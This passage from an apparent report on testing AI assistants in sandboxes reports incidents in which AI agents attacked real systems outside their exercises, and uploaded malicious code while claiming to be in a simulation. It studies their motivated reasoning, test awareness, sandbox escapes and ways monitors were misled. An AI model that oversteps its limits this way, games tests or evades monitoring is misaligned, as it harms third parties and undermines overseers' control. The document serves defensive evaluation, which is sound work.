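### Where the method breaks

Some planted secrets are too obvious. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tests whether agents leak passwords and keys. Every fake credential in the test starts with an explicit prefix, and the test uses only internet addresses that can never belong to anyone. This design is very safe, but a model might recognise the prefix or the addresses as signs of a test. The firm can instead make its secrets look like its real reference numbers, and the domains it controls for its invented addresses will also look normal.

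A search for exact strings misses leaks that are reworded. For example, an assistant could tell a supplier that a client is about to close its Leeds factory without including the planted reference number. Baek and colleagues had a language model read each message the agent sent, partly to catch such rewording. They asked it narrow questions, such as whether any email contained a key, because these leave less room for error than asking whether an email contained anything sensitive. People still had to check a sample of the model's decisions.

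Hidden markers in a document's text do not solve this. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) describes markers that let an AI vendor recognise stolen documents, and reports no false alarms in its tests. A thief can remove the marker by having a model paraphrase the text, but the resulting copy is less accurate. An AI office assistant routinely paraphrases documents, so it could remove the markers without anyone intending it.

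An agent can leak a secret across several messages even if no single message contains it. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) tests whether an outsider who sees only a research agent's web searches can infer private facts about the company it works for. Searches for redundancy law, factory clearance firms and commercial property in Leeds would reveal a plan to close a factory about as clearly as a leaked memo. To find this kind of leak, the team has to give someone the full list of searches from a session and ask what they can infer.

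The team may also fail to record some routes by which data can leak. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a way to detect agents leaking planted credentials, but it does not cover credentials that an agent passes in the structured part of a request to another program, which is how agents often use them. If the assistant consists of several agents, they may also pass private data to one another, which a stand-in at the edge of the sandbox would miss. *AgentLeak* (2026) tests this kind of leak in 1,000 scenarios.

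For many firms, the largest gap is the vendor's cloud. If the assistant runs there, the vendor's machines open the links, and the traffic never passes through the firm's stand-ins. The team can still put the address of a web server it owns in the hostile emails, and any request to that server from the vendor's machines will arrive with the secret in it. This catches only leaks to addresses the team supplied, not to ones the assistant found or made up.

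Finally, a stand-in may give wrong answers. The gateway that Sadon and colleagues used sometimes reported that a change had succeeded without making it, so an agent that checked would find the old record. The agent might then repeat the action or report a fault, and the team would learn little from either about how it behaves with a working system. A fake mail server that accepts every address can also hide an agent's mistakes. In the institutes' tests, agents sometimes guessed a new employee's email address instead of looking it up, and got the company's domain wrong. With a real server, such a message might bounce or deliver an employee's details to a stranger. The stand-in should therefore reject addresses that do not exist in the invented world, as a real server often would, and keep a copy of the message so that the team can see what the agent tried to send.

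## Whether behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use

A model may recognise that it is in a test even when the stand-ins are well built. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it can distort results in either direction. An assistant that suspects it is being checked may take more care than it would at work, which makes it look safer than it is. It may also look more dangerous than it is if it decides its clients are invented and treats them worse than it would treat real people.

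*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measures "simulation awareness", a model's belief that its surroundings are fake, separately from "evaluation awareness", its suspicion that the test is about its alignment. AISI (2026) uses "alignment" to mean whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. A model can have one suspicion without the other. For example, an agent in a hacking exercise may correctly assume that the network is simulated and that somebody is measuring its skill, without suspecting that the testers are also watching whether it keeps to the rules.

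### What an agent can learn from inside a sandbox

AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment with OpenClaw, the agent that Summer Yue had connected to her inbox. AISI put it in a sandbox and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why it had been deployed. At first the agent could reach nothing outside the sandbox except the relays that connected it to language models.

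The agent identified AISI by name and worked out the full name of the employee running the agent. It also built a detailed picture of part of AISI's cloud systems and an accurate timeline of some of its research. The testers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found new ways to recover the same information. It combined what it found with its existing knowledge of AISI's work and concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation.

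This worries AISI for two reasons. An agent that uses outside services could pass such details on to them, and an agent that knows it is in a test may behave differently, perhaps by deliberately doing badly to seem less capable. Removing every identifying detail may not help, because the agent can also infer that it is in a test from an empty environment, one without the old downloads, half-finished drafts and calendar entries of a real office computer.

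AISI told the agent to look for clues, so the experiment shows what an agent can find out, but not how often one would notice clues while answering someone's mail. An agent that finds AISI's name has good reason to suspect an evaluation, because AISI evaluates models. Finding the firm's name gives the assistant no such reason, because it would work at the firm in real use too. The firm's team should therefore leave ordinary company details in the sandbox and remove only those that would be harmful if they leaked.

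### Realistic surroundings, recognisable tasks

AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* tries to separate clues in the environment from clues in the task. AISI had three Claude models act as coding agents inside an AI company and tested whether they would sabotage safety research. The models were Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, all older than those in the July 2026 incidents. AISI built the environment on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic that uses language models to simulate the world around the model under test. AISI's additions to Petri made the models much less likely to consider that they might be in a test.

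AISI then took tasks from its own staff's use of Claude Code, removed identifying details, and ran summarised versions of the tasks through the simulated environment. It showed the models records of these runs and of the real work. In some trials it asked which of two records looked more like an evaluation, and in others it asked whether a single record came from an evaluation.

The models could not reliably tell real work from the same kind of task run in the simulation, but they could reliably tell the sabotage tests from ordinary use. AISI had dealt with most of the clues in the surroundings, but the situations it wanted to test were still recognisable.

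A firm should expect the same difficulty. It can fill a test mailbox with plausible messages about invoices and holidays, but the email that orders the assistant to forward a client's bank details will still be unusual. But the result probably overstates how often a model at work would suspect a test, because recognising a test when asked is easier than noticing one unprompted.

AISI found no sabotage by any of the three models. Two of them frequently refused certain safety research tasks, and a model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it. AISI also concedes that its method might miss sabotage by a sophisticated model that attempts it only when confident of success.

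### How Claude explained away real targets

In the Irregular evaluations, by contrast, the prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but the systems the models reached were real. In its September assessment, Anthropic examined three of these models and found that they handled the contradiction in quite different ways.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network and shared a name with the fictional target. The model almost never questioned that assumption. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the record with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

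The unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether its internet connection was real. Most of the evidence it found suggested the connection was real, but it concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It eventually realised its mistake and stopped at once, but this may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most of Anthropic's re-runs.

Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded the malicious package to PyPI, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to interpret it as a sign that the system was real. At several points in the original run, when the model encountered such a sign, it noted that its next step would work whether or not the system was real.

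Anthropic then edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real. Mythos 5 became more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous, and then it stopped. It also admitted possible harm more readily when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would read the answer.

Anthropic now regrets the strong claims it made in July about what Claude believed, which it based on what Claude wrote. It found some weak evidence in Mythos 5's internal activity that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

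### The replay of the AISI incident

In August, AISI researchers were not yet sure how far the agent in AISI's own incident had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios. To find out, Järviniemi and colleagues, who work at AISI, replayed the most serious run. They cut off the record just before Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the GitHub project, compacted it into a summary, and had the model continue from there.

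The original summaries used words such as "persona" for real people, which made the model's earlier guess look like an established fact when the summaries were fed back to it. The researchers replaced these words with neutral ones and added up to 16 statements or clues that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and that the agent was on the real internet. Petri simulated everything that followed, so nothing reached the maintainer.

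For each version of the summary, the researchers let Mythos 5 carry on with the task and separately asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise. After about four edits, the model usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But the edits did not change what it did, and even with all 16 it continued the attack in every run. The researchers counted both preparing and carrying out a further attack as continuing.

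With an added section that said DO NOT ATTACK, Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs, far fewer than before.

Five other models (Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also frequently attacked in situations where they said the attack would harm someone. The size of this gap depends on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and at most a slight one in the others. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack.

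Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day as AISI's findings, covers all nine runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions and examines the GitHub attack in depth. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered that attack about as serious as the PyPI one. It also reports that recognising the harm early made an attack less likely, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

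### What false belief leaves unexplained

Mythos 5's belief about whether the maintainer was real does not seem to have determined what it did. If it had attacked because it believed the maintainer was fictional, telling it otherwise should have reduced the attacks. Telling it did change its answers, so it had registered the information, but the attacks continued.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it settled on whatever conclusion let it continue. Their best evidence is how poor its arguments were. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. It also treated dates in 2026 as a sign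 of a simulation, although the year was 2026.

Every invalid reason on the list supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary mistakes would presumably have sometimes supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also gave more of these reasons than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them.

This is not conclusive, because a model's answer to a direct question may not reflect what it relied on while working. The question raises the possibility of harm, which the model might otherwise never have considered. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm. The replay was also a simulation, so a model that called the maintainer simulated was right about the replay, even if its reasons were bad. The researchers believe this does not undermine their main findings, but they left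 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part because it was too aware of the simulation.

AISI's replay is also hard to reconcile fully with Anthropic's experiments, in which unambiguous evidence did make Mythos 5 stop. The two groups studied different incidents and made different edits. Still, an outright prohibition had a much larger effect in AISI's replay than 16 facts about the maintainer, and clues about authorisation had a large effect on Opus 4.7. These models may respond more to what they are allowed to do than to whether the target is real.

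If an assistant misbehaves in the firm's sandbox, the vendor may argue that the assistant knew the mailbox was fake. The replay makes this a weak excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said its surroundings are simulated.

All of this evidence comes from hacking exercises, and Järviniemi and colleagues do not show that it carries over to other work. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. That seems right for the most extreme actions. But the mismatch between what a model says and what it does may not be limited to hacking. In a business test, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, even though it had earlier described it as unethical.

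### Whether newer models are better or more suspicious

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out how common such attacks are. In each one, the model had a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to break into it. The researchers measured how often the model instead tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | What makes the figure hard to interpret |
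|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Relatively little: its reasoning raised the idea of an alignment test in only 2% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | It stated that the results of its actions were fabricated in 89% of runs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | It ran out of room for text in 153 of 200 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | It stated that results were fabricated in 24% of runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | It suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 |
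| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | The same |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | The same |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | It usually held back because of practical obstacles |

Newer Claude models clearly did better than Mythos 5, but the reason is uncertain. Anthropic credits changes in training, and reported in its September assessment that adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they guessed what the test was for. Both explanations may be partly true.

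Models do not write down every suspicion that they are being tested, so selecting only the runs in which a model showed none may still include runs in which it was suspicious. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in 2% of runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those guesses, so the level of suspicion during the task could be anywhere between the two figures.

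A model may behave worse in a test than it would in use. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model carried out these attacks, which reach victims through software they trust, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It usually said that nothing it touched was real, so it might be more careful on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the attacks broke the rules of the exercise even if everything was simulated. Anthropic had a similar difficulty when it recreated its own Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but the two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

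GPT-5.5's score of zero also looks better than it is. When the model gave up on an attack, its main reason was usually difficulty, such as being unable to create an account. It might well go further with fewer obstacles. The same applies to a mail assistant that did not forward a file because the attachment was too large. A reviewer should find out why an assistant held back before counting that restraint as good behaviour.

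### Which configuration to test

A model can also behave differently in use because the software around it, which developers call a harness, is different. The harness gives the model its tools, passes on the results and usually adds a system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reported a hundredfold drop in attempts to compromise infrastructure with a production harness and system prompt, compared with the light, generic prompts the company uses to evaluate research models.

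OpenAI's wording for this figure, "can drop", describes what is possible, not what usually happens. OpenAI also names the ChatGPT harness in one part of its report and the harness of Codex, its programming agent, in another. The comparison changes the harness and the prompt together, so it does not show how much each contributes. The prompt probably matters a good deal, since the Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

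An approval decision should rest on tests of the finished product, because results from a bare model could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. This also applies to published safety tests in a vendor's sales pack. For example, AISI ran the GPT-6 Astra test with the classifiers that block hacking switched off, so the attack rate it measured is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT would attack.

A less protected version is still useful for finding possible failures. Suppose a bare model mishandles a hostile email in 20% of runs and the finished product does so in 0.2%. Fifty runs would almost certainly reveal the failure in the bare model, but would have only about a 1 in 10 chance of revealing it in the product. A firm that can reach the same model through the vendor's programming interface could therefore use the bare version to find failures, then run the worst cases many more times on the product.

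The comparison also shows how much the firm depends on text that the vendor can change at any time. If the bare model fails a hundred times as often, one careless edit to the system prompt could undo most of the protection. The firm can ask the vendor to announce changes to the prompt, though many vendors may refuse. The firm also needs to pay attention to optional safeguards, such as a review mode in OpenAI's Codex in which a second model checks actions that need extra permissions. In preliminary tests, this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the Hugging Face runs that OpenAI checked. A customer who turns it off to save time is no longer using the product that OpenAI tested.

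Testing the production version also gives the model less reason to suspect a test, because it sees the system prompt and tools it would have in ordinary use rather than a bare prompt and a few crude tools.

### Tests built from records of real use

Records of use are a promising source of test material, since models could not tell AISI's summarised tasks from real work. In work that Järviniemi and colleagues cite, OpenAI has used its internal Codex traffic to simulate deployment and forecast misbehaviour. OpenAI reported simulation awareness in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic, or about 1 case in 130. That is low compared with most of the hacking simulations, but at the same rate, an office assistant that handled 20,000 requests a day would suspect a simulation about 150 times a day while doing real work. A model's statement that it is in a simulation is therefore poor evidence that it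 is in one.

To build such a test, the firm would take an employee's past request, restore the mail and files as they were at the time, remove the old answer and let the new version of the assistant respond. This is easy for a single answer but harder for longer tasks, because the new version may search for a different file or write to a different person, and the record does not show what would have happened next. A substitute, such as a stand-in service or a language model, has to generate the missing responses, and from then on the test is a simulation again.

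A firm that has not yet adopted the assistant has no such records. It could start with its staff's searches in the existing mail system, or ask a dozen volunteers to spend a week listing what they would have asked an assistant. People ask for different things once they have used a tool for a while, so the team would need to replace these requests with real ones later.

The main drawback is the loss of privacy. A faithful replay requires the real mail, which the synthetic mailbox was meant to keep out of the sandbox. The requests can be sensitive even without the mail. Someone may ask for help with a letter about a diagnosis, or for every message in which a manager criticised them. Employees who make such requests are unlikely to expect a test team to read them six months later.

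AISI used summaries without names, which reduces the risk, but its summaries covered its own staff's programming tasks, which are probably less personal than office mail. A summary can also leave out the awkward details that make a request difficult. "Find the email where Priya agreed to the discount, I think it was before Easter" is a harder test than "find an email about pricing". If the firm keeps the original wording and invents the mail, somebody has to write Priya's email and several misleading ones from around the same date. That is slow, but 50 well-made cases may be more useful than thousands of generated ones.

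If the team uses original records, it should ask the employees concerned for permission, keep the records under the same access rules as the mail they came from, and delete them after the test. The firm should also ask whether the vendor builds tests from its customers' records, since the vendor may hold far more records than the firm does.

Testers still have to add hostile messages to these records, and those messages may give the test away. Fraudulent emails caught by the firm's spam filter are better material than invented ones because they have the spelling, signatures and excuses that real senders use. The filter has probably caught hundreds. The team can copy these emails, replace the links and attachments with harmless ones, and add its injected instructions.

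## Checks before a test and monitoring during it

Once the test material is ready, somebody has to confirm that the sandbox is in the state everyone assumes and then watch the runs. Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that before the summer of 2026 it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It also needed explicit limits in the prompt, a procedure for confirming that a sandbox is sealed, and monitoring that allowed intervention during a run.

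Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to practices covering these points. The practices do not apply to customers using ordinary, safeguarded models, but most are cheap enough for a firm to adapt.

### Confirming that the network is closed

Under these rules, a hacking evaluation normally runs in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's own interface, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation. One check is not enough because, as OpenAI points out, security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. When Anthropic searched recent internal evaluations, it found various misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

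Trying to load an outside page from the test machine would reveal a connection like the one at Irregular. It would not have revealed the route OpenAI's agents took, because OpenAI's controls refused direct connections and the agents went through the package service. The tester therefore has to list every service the sandbox can reach and find out where each one can connect. For the firm's assistant, that list might include the vendor's model, the stand-in mail server and an easily forgotten program that generates link previews.

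### Probing the sandbox under supervision

Anthropic also wants the model under test to attack the sandbox before the evaluation starts. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, and it is told to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, the internet connection stays off, and ideally the exercise runs inside a second sandbox.

Anthropic recommends testing the sandbox at length before an evaluation, because the evaluation may consist of thousands of runs. If an agent escapes in one run in 1,000, twenty trial runs have only about a 2% chance of revealing the problem, but an evaluation of 3,000 runs has about a 95% chance of at least one escape.

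A clean test result doesn't guarantee that a sandbox is secure. OpenAI had tested and validated its own sandbox before agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service. OpenAI is now building tools that use its models to attack its research environments regularly. The firm probably doesn't need to have a mail assistant attack the sandbox it runs in. But if the assistant can run code, the firm should ask the vendor for the results of such a test or hire somebody to do one.

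### Checking that the task can be solved

Anthropic asks its partners to confirm that each task is solvable in principle, because an agent whose target is offline often looks for another way to finish. AISI is adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

Broken tasks are common. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems that included broken tasks, misconfiguration and opportunities to cheat. The share may differ for evaluations, but few organisations are likely to check theirs as thoroughly.

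The danger also exists outside hacking exercises. Anthropic simulated software engineering, data engineering and operations tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking the sandbox boundary. Claude Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in about 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. The simulations were designed to provoke this behaviour, so the rates in ordinary work may be much lower.

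The most reliable check is to have a person or script complete the task inside the sandbox, with the agent's permissions, shortly before the run. A task that works on the tester's laptop may be impossible in the sandbox because a shared folder is missing. If the firm deliberately includes a few impossible tasks, it should know which ones and use stand-in services for all of them.

An agent also needs a way to give up. In Anthropic's January incident, the model tried to abort when its target became inaccessible and seven more times later in the run. A working "stop and report" function might have prevented the attack.

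### Writing limits as instructions

Anthropic recommends that every prompt state the permitted targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. The boundaries should be written as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access").

A prompt's claim that the model has no internet access is true only if the tester has configured the sandbox correctly, and at Irregular the sandbox was misconfigured. Claude reached a real website there, which contradicted the prompt. Claude could reconcile the two by concluding that the page was fake, and Anthropic thinks the false statement may have led Claude to question whether the systems were real. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if the network is open by mistake, and a page that loads gives the model no reason to think the internet is simulated.

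AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people. It explains that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably never have gone online if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope.

That is plausible, but an instruction is a much weaker safeguard than a closed network. In AISI's replay, Mythos 5 sometimes continued the attack despite an explicit order not to.

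For the firm's assistant, the instructions might be: "You may read the mail and shared files of the employee you are working for. You should not open links in messages from outside the firm. If you cannot finish the task within these limits, stop and explain why." The team should use this text in the test only if the assistant will also have it in production. Agents can behave very differently without stated limits, so a test with extra instructions would assess a more careful assistant than the one the firm plans to use.

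### What to record and what should raise an alarm

A written scope also gives a monitor something to compare the agent's behaviour with. Anthropic asks evaluators to continuously monitor the model's reasoning (the text in which it works through a task before acting), its actions and its network activity. The monitor may be a set of fixed rules or another model, and it must be given the scope of the exercise because an action such as opening a stranger's link can be a violation in one test and the purpose of another.

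For the mail assistant, fixed rules could cover the clearest cases, such as a connection to an unlisted address, a login with an unfamiliar account or a planted secret in an outgoing message. A model is more useful for behaviour that no simple rule describes, such as a reply that gives a supplier more information than the supplier needs.

Ordinary security monitoring raised the alarms at OpenAI and AISI in the summer. It is valuable because it doesn't depend on understanding the agent, but it may detect a problem only after the agent has done something drastic.

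Reading the agent's reasoning can reveal a plan earlier, but it can also mislead the monitor. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on records of its own incidents. In the Mythos 5 case, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it treated the activity as allowed, based on the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. With the unreleased research model, the monitor caught the incident but would probably have missed it if the model had not written about the harm it had done. A monitor should therefore assess the actions both with and without the reasoning.

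AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. Several of the properties that make monitoring possible are also weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A firm whose assistant runs in the vendor's cloud may be unable to see the assistant's reasoning or all of its actions, so it should find out before the trial which records the vendor will provide and how quickly.

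### Three ways to stop a run

Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI have all changed how they monitor tests, but they give different roles to software and people.

| Organisation | What triggers a response | Who or what stops the run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An attempt to probe or escape the environment aggressively, or unexpected internet access | A classifier, which then alerts a person | A false alarm ends a valid run |
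| OpenAI | Signs of misbehaviour in the model's reasoning and actions | Staff, who should pause the activity unless they can show that a severe alert is false | The agent can keep working while people decide |
| AISI | An action outside the scope of the evaluation | Monitoring that can flag or block the action | Somebody has to define the scope well for each evaluation |

Anthropic's classifier checks each action before it runs. If it detects an attempt to escape, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a modified version for training, designed not to give the model an incentive to evade the monitoring.

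OpenAI leaves more of the decision to people. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something concerning, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. The people paged can end the experiment. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody responds.

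The second of those limits matters more because it changes what happens when staff are unsure. After the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff let the run continue. To do that under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alarm was false, and it wasn't. A pause that day would have come two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, the rule applies to alerts from the monitors that read a model's reasoning, and the June alert came from a network tool, so the rule might not have applied.

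AISI stopped its runs within about an hour of its alert, but three days after the behaviour began. It promised purpose-built, real-time monitoring of evaluations and paused its riskiest hacking evaluations in the meantime. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that this monitoring was in place, along with tighter internet controls and changes to evaluation design, and that most evaluations could resume.

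An hour's delay might be acceptable for an attack that takes days, but it is far too long for a mail assistant that can send a client's file to a stranger in a second. If the assistant has any real connection, the firm needs something like Anthropic's approach, in which software blocks the action first and a person reviews it afterwards.

However, a monitor that ends the run at the first violation prevents evaluators from seeing what the agent would do next, much as a closed network does. Claude Code's auto mode refuses a dangerous action but lets the agent continue, so evaluators can see how it responds. When Anthropic replayed parts of its incidents with this mode on, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was refused again, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target.

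If every service in the test is a stand-in, the firm can usually let the run continue and record everything. If the tool can reach a real person or system, the firm should end the run at once, even though it will lose information. It should not count an interrupted run as clean.

### A monitor tested in hindsight

Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI used monitors to read models' reasoning in many of its main training runs and most of its internal programming agents, but not in the evaluations where the attack began. OpenAI later tested its monitoring on records of the incident. It concluded that its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

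This is useful evidence that the warning signs were in the agents' reasoning and that software could recognise them. It also suggests that much of the problem was gaps in monitoring coverage, which are easier to fix than a monitor that does not work. But it is weaker than evidence from an alarm raised during a live run, for several reasons.

OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation, using what it had learned about this kind of behaviour. If OpenAI tested a system that included those improvements, the system had an advantage that no monitor could have had in July. A fairer test would use an incident that nobody had studied while building the monitor.

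The result also does not show how many false alarms the monitor would have raised on other runs, which matters because a detector can catch every incident by flagging nearly everything. When Anthropic applied its hacking classifiers to its own incidents, the classifiers triggered almost at the start, probably because the prompts described an attack exercise. They would presumably have stopped many legitimate exercises too, and Anthropic does not use them in hacking evaluations because they flag so much.

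A correct alarm helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June nobody stopped the run. Staff paged at three in the morning do not know whether that alarm will turn out to be important.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who examined the incident at OpenAI's offices, have not independently checked the result either. They write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that confirming its claims was outside their remit.

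A firm can get better evidence about its monitoring by running a drill. During an ordinary test session, a tester sends a planted secret to a stand-in server without warning the people on duty. The team then measures how long it takes for the alarm to go off, someone to respond and the run to stop. OpenAI is adding automated checks of this general kind.

### The limits of looking back

Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Claude attacked outside systems in seven runs across the four known incidents, and a team that reviewed one transcript in every hundred would have only about a 7% chance of seeing any of them.

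A full search can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search, in July, covered 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It used an AI agent because there were so many runs and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have had internet access, including those from the January incident. This is a particular risk when the original fault is a misconfiguration, because the people choosing which records to search may still be wrong about which machines were online.

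*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude reviewed in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

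That is much more reassuring than the first search, although it does not rule out less serious cases or any that showed no sign of internet access in the first stage. The search also took a huge effort, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* doubts that many other developers could do anything similar. It also points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it.

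Above all, a search comes too late to prevent harm. Anthropic did not find the January attack until August, so the affected organisations lost months in which they could have changed passwords or checked what the model had taken.

The firm's records will be far smaller, and it can make them easier to search by logging every connection each session opens, in a place the assistant cannot change. If the team later discovers that a setting was wrong, it can list the affected sessions from the log instead of relying on anyone's memory of which ones were supposed to be offline.

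## Moving from the sandbox to production in stages

An organisation can learn how an AI tool handles real work only by letting it do some, even if the tool does well on invented data. In a staged rollout, the organisation gives the tool more users, data and permissions in steps, and sets a condition for moving from each step to the next. The aim is to find each new kind of failure while the damage it can do is limited.

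### Six stages

Organisations divide the path differently, and some merge or skip steps. A cautious version has six stages.

| Stage | Failures that first become visible | What the organisation could lose | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data in isolation | Leaks of planted secrets, obedience to hostile messages | Very little, unless the data carries traces of real records | The team has fixed the serious faults and retested |
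| Public or low-sensitivity data | Errors caused by messy real records | Little, if nobody adds confidential material | Testers keep to the data rule, and somebody has agreed to support the tool |
| Copy of live work, with outputs nobody acts on | Over-shared files, wrong labels, forgotten passwords | The confidentiality of everything in the copy | Reviewers find no serious disclosure in the outputs |
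| Read-only access for a few users | Unexpected requests, hostile mail from real strangers | Any data those users can open | The organisation has practised cutting off access |
| Limited write access with approval | Wrong recipients, bad edits, careless approvals | Whatever a mistaken approval lets through | Approvers catch deliberate mistakes, and a trial restore from backup works |
| General use | Rare failures, and problems of scale | Anything the tool's permissions allow | None, but limits and monitoring stay |

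A tool with read-only access cannot change the organisation's records, but it may still be able to send the contents of files elsewhere. EchoLeak worked this way. The limits on outbound access therefore have to stay in place when the tool leaves the sandbox.

It also helps to expand the tool's rollout in only one way at a time. If a firm adds 200 users, access to the finance department's files and permission to send mail in the same week, and something goes wrong, the team won't know which change to reverse.

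### Early stages in the public sector

California's Department of Technology has run sandboxes for generative AI since 2023. It builds each one for a particular department and vendor, according to StateTech's *AI Sandboxes Let State Government Employees Experiment Safely* (2025). Each sandbox has 20 terabytes of storage for test data and no connection to state systems, and all the test data must be publicly available. A senior cybersecurity administrator monitors the activity. Projects have included traffic management and inspections of health care facilities.

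Public data can be a good test because it is real, and so may contain the duplicates, gaps and old formats that generated data tends to lack. But because anybody may read it, a test cannot show whether the tool would reveal something to the wrong person. California's rule therefore suits a trial of usefulness better than a trial of confidentiality.

Hartford keeps test data separate from production data while it tries out AI features with Accela and OpenGov, which sell software to local governments. A city may also keep live permits and budgets in such products, so it has to separate test and production data there as well as in its own cloud account.

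The UK's Department for Environment, Food & Rural Affairs (Defra) sorts tools into three groups. Staff may use approved tools if they follow the guidance for each one, and may not yet use those under review. ChatGPT and Google Gemini are "approved with restrictions", which means staff may enter only information already in the public domain. This rule is easy to understand, but it depends on staff following it, and someone in a hurry can still paste in a confidential letter.

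New Jersey's assistant has a similar gap, because employees can attach documents to their prompts. StateTech reports that about a fifth of state employees have used the assistant, and that they entered more than half a million prompts in its first year. It is a tool in general use with very few permissions, although the state calls it a sandbox. Stopping at this stage may be sensible, since many employees only need help with drafting and summarising.

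Jason Snyder, Massachusetts's chief information officer, told Government Technology that useful experiments could reach production with nobody to support them. The state's AI team therefore works out who will run each one. Some ideas never enter the sandbox. The team turned down a proposal to map the state Capitol, for example, for physical security reasons.

### The six agencies' advice

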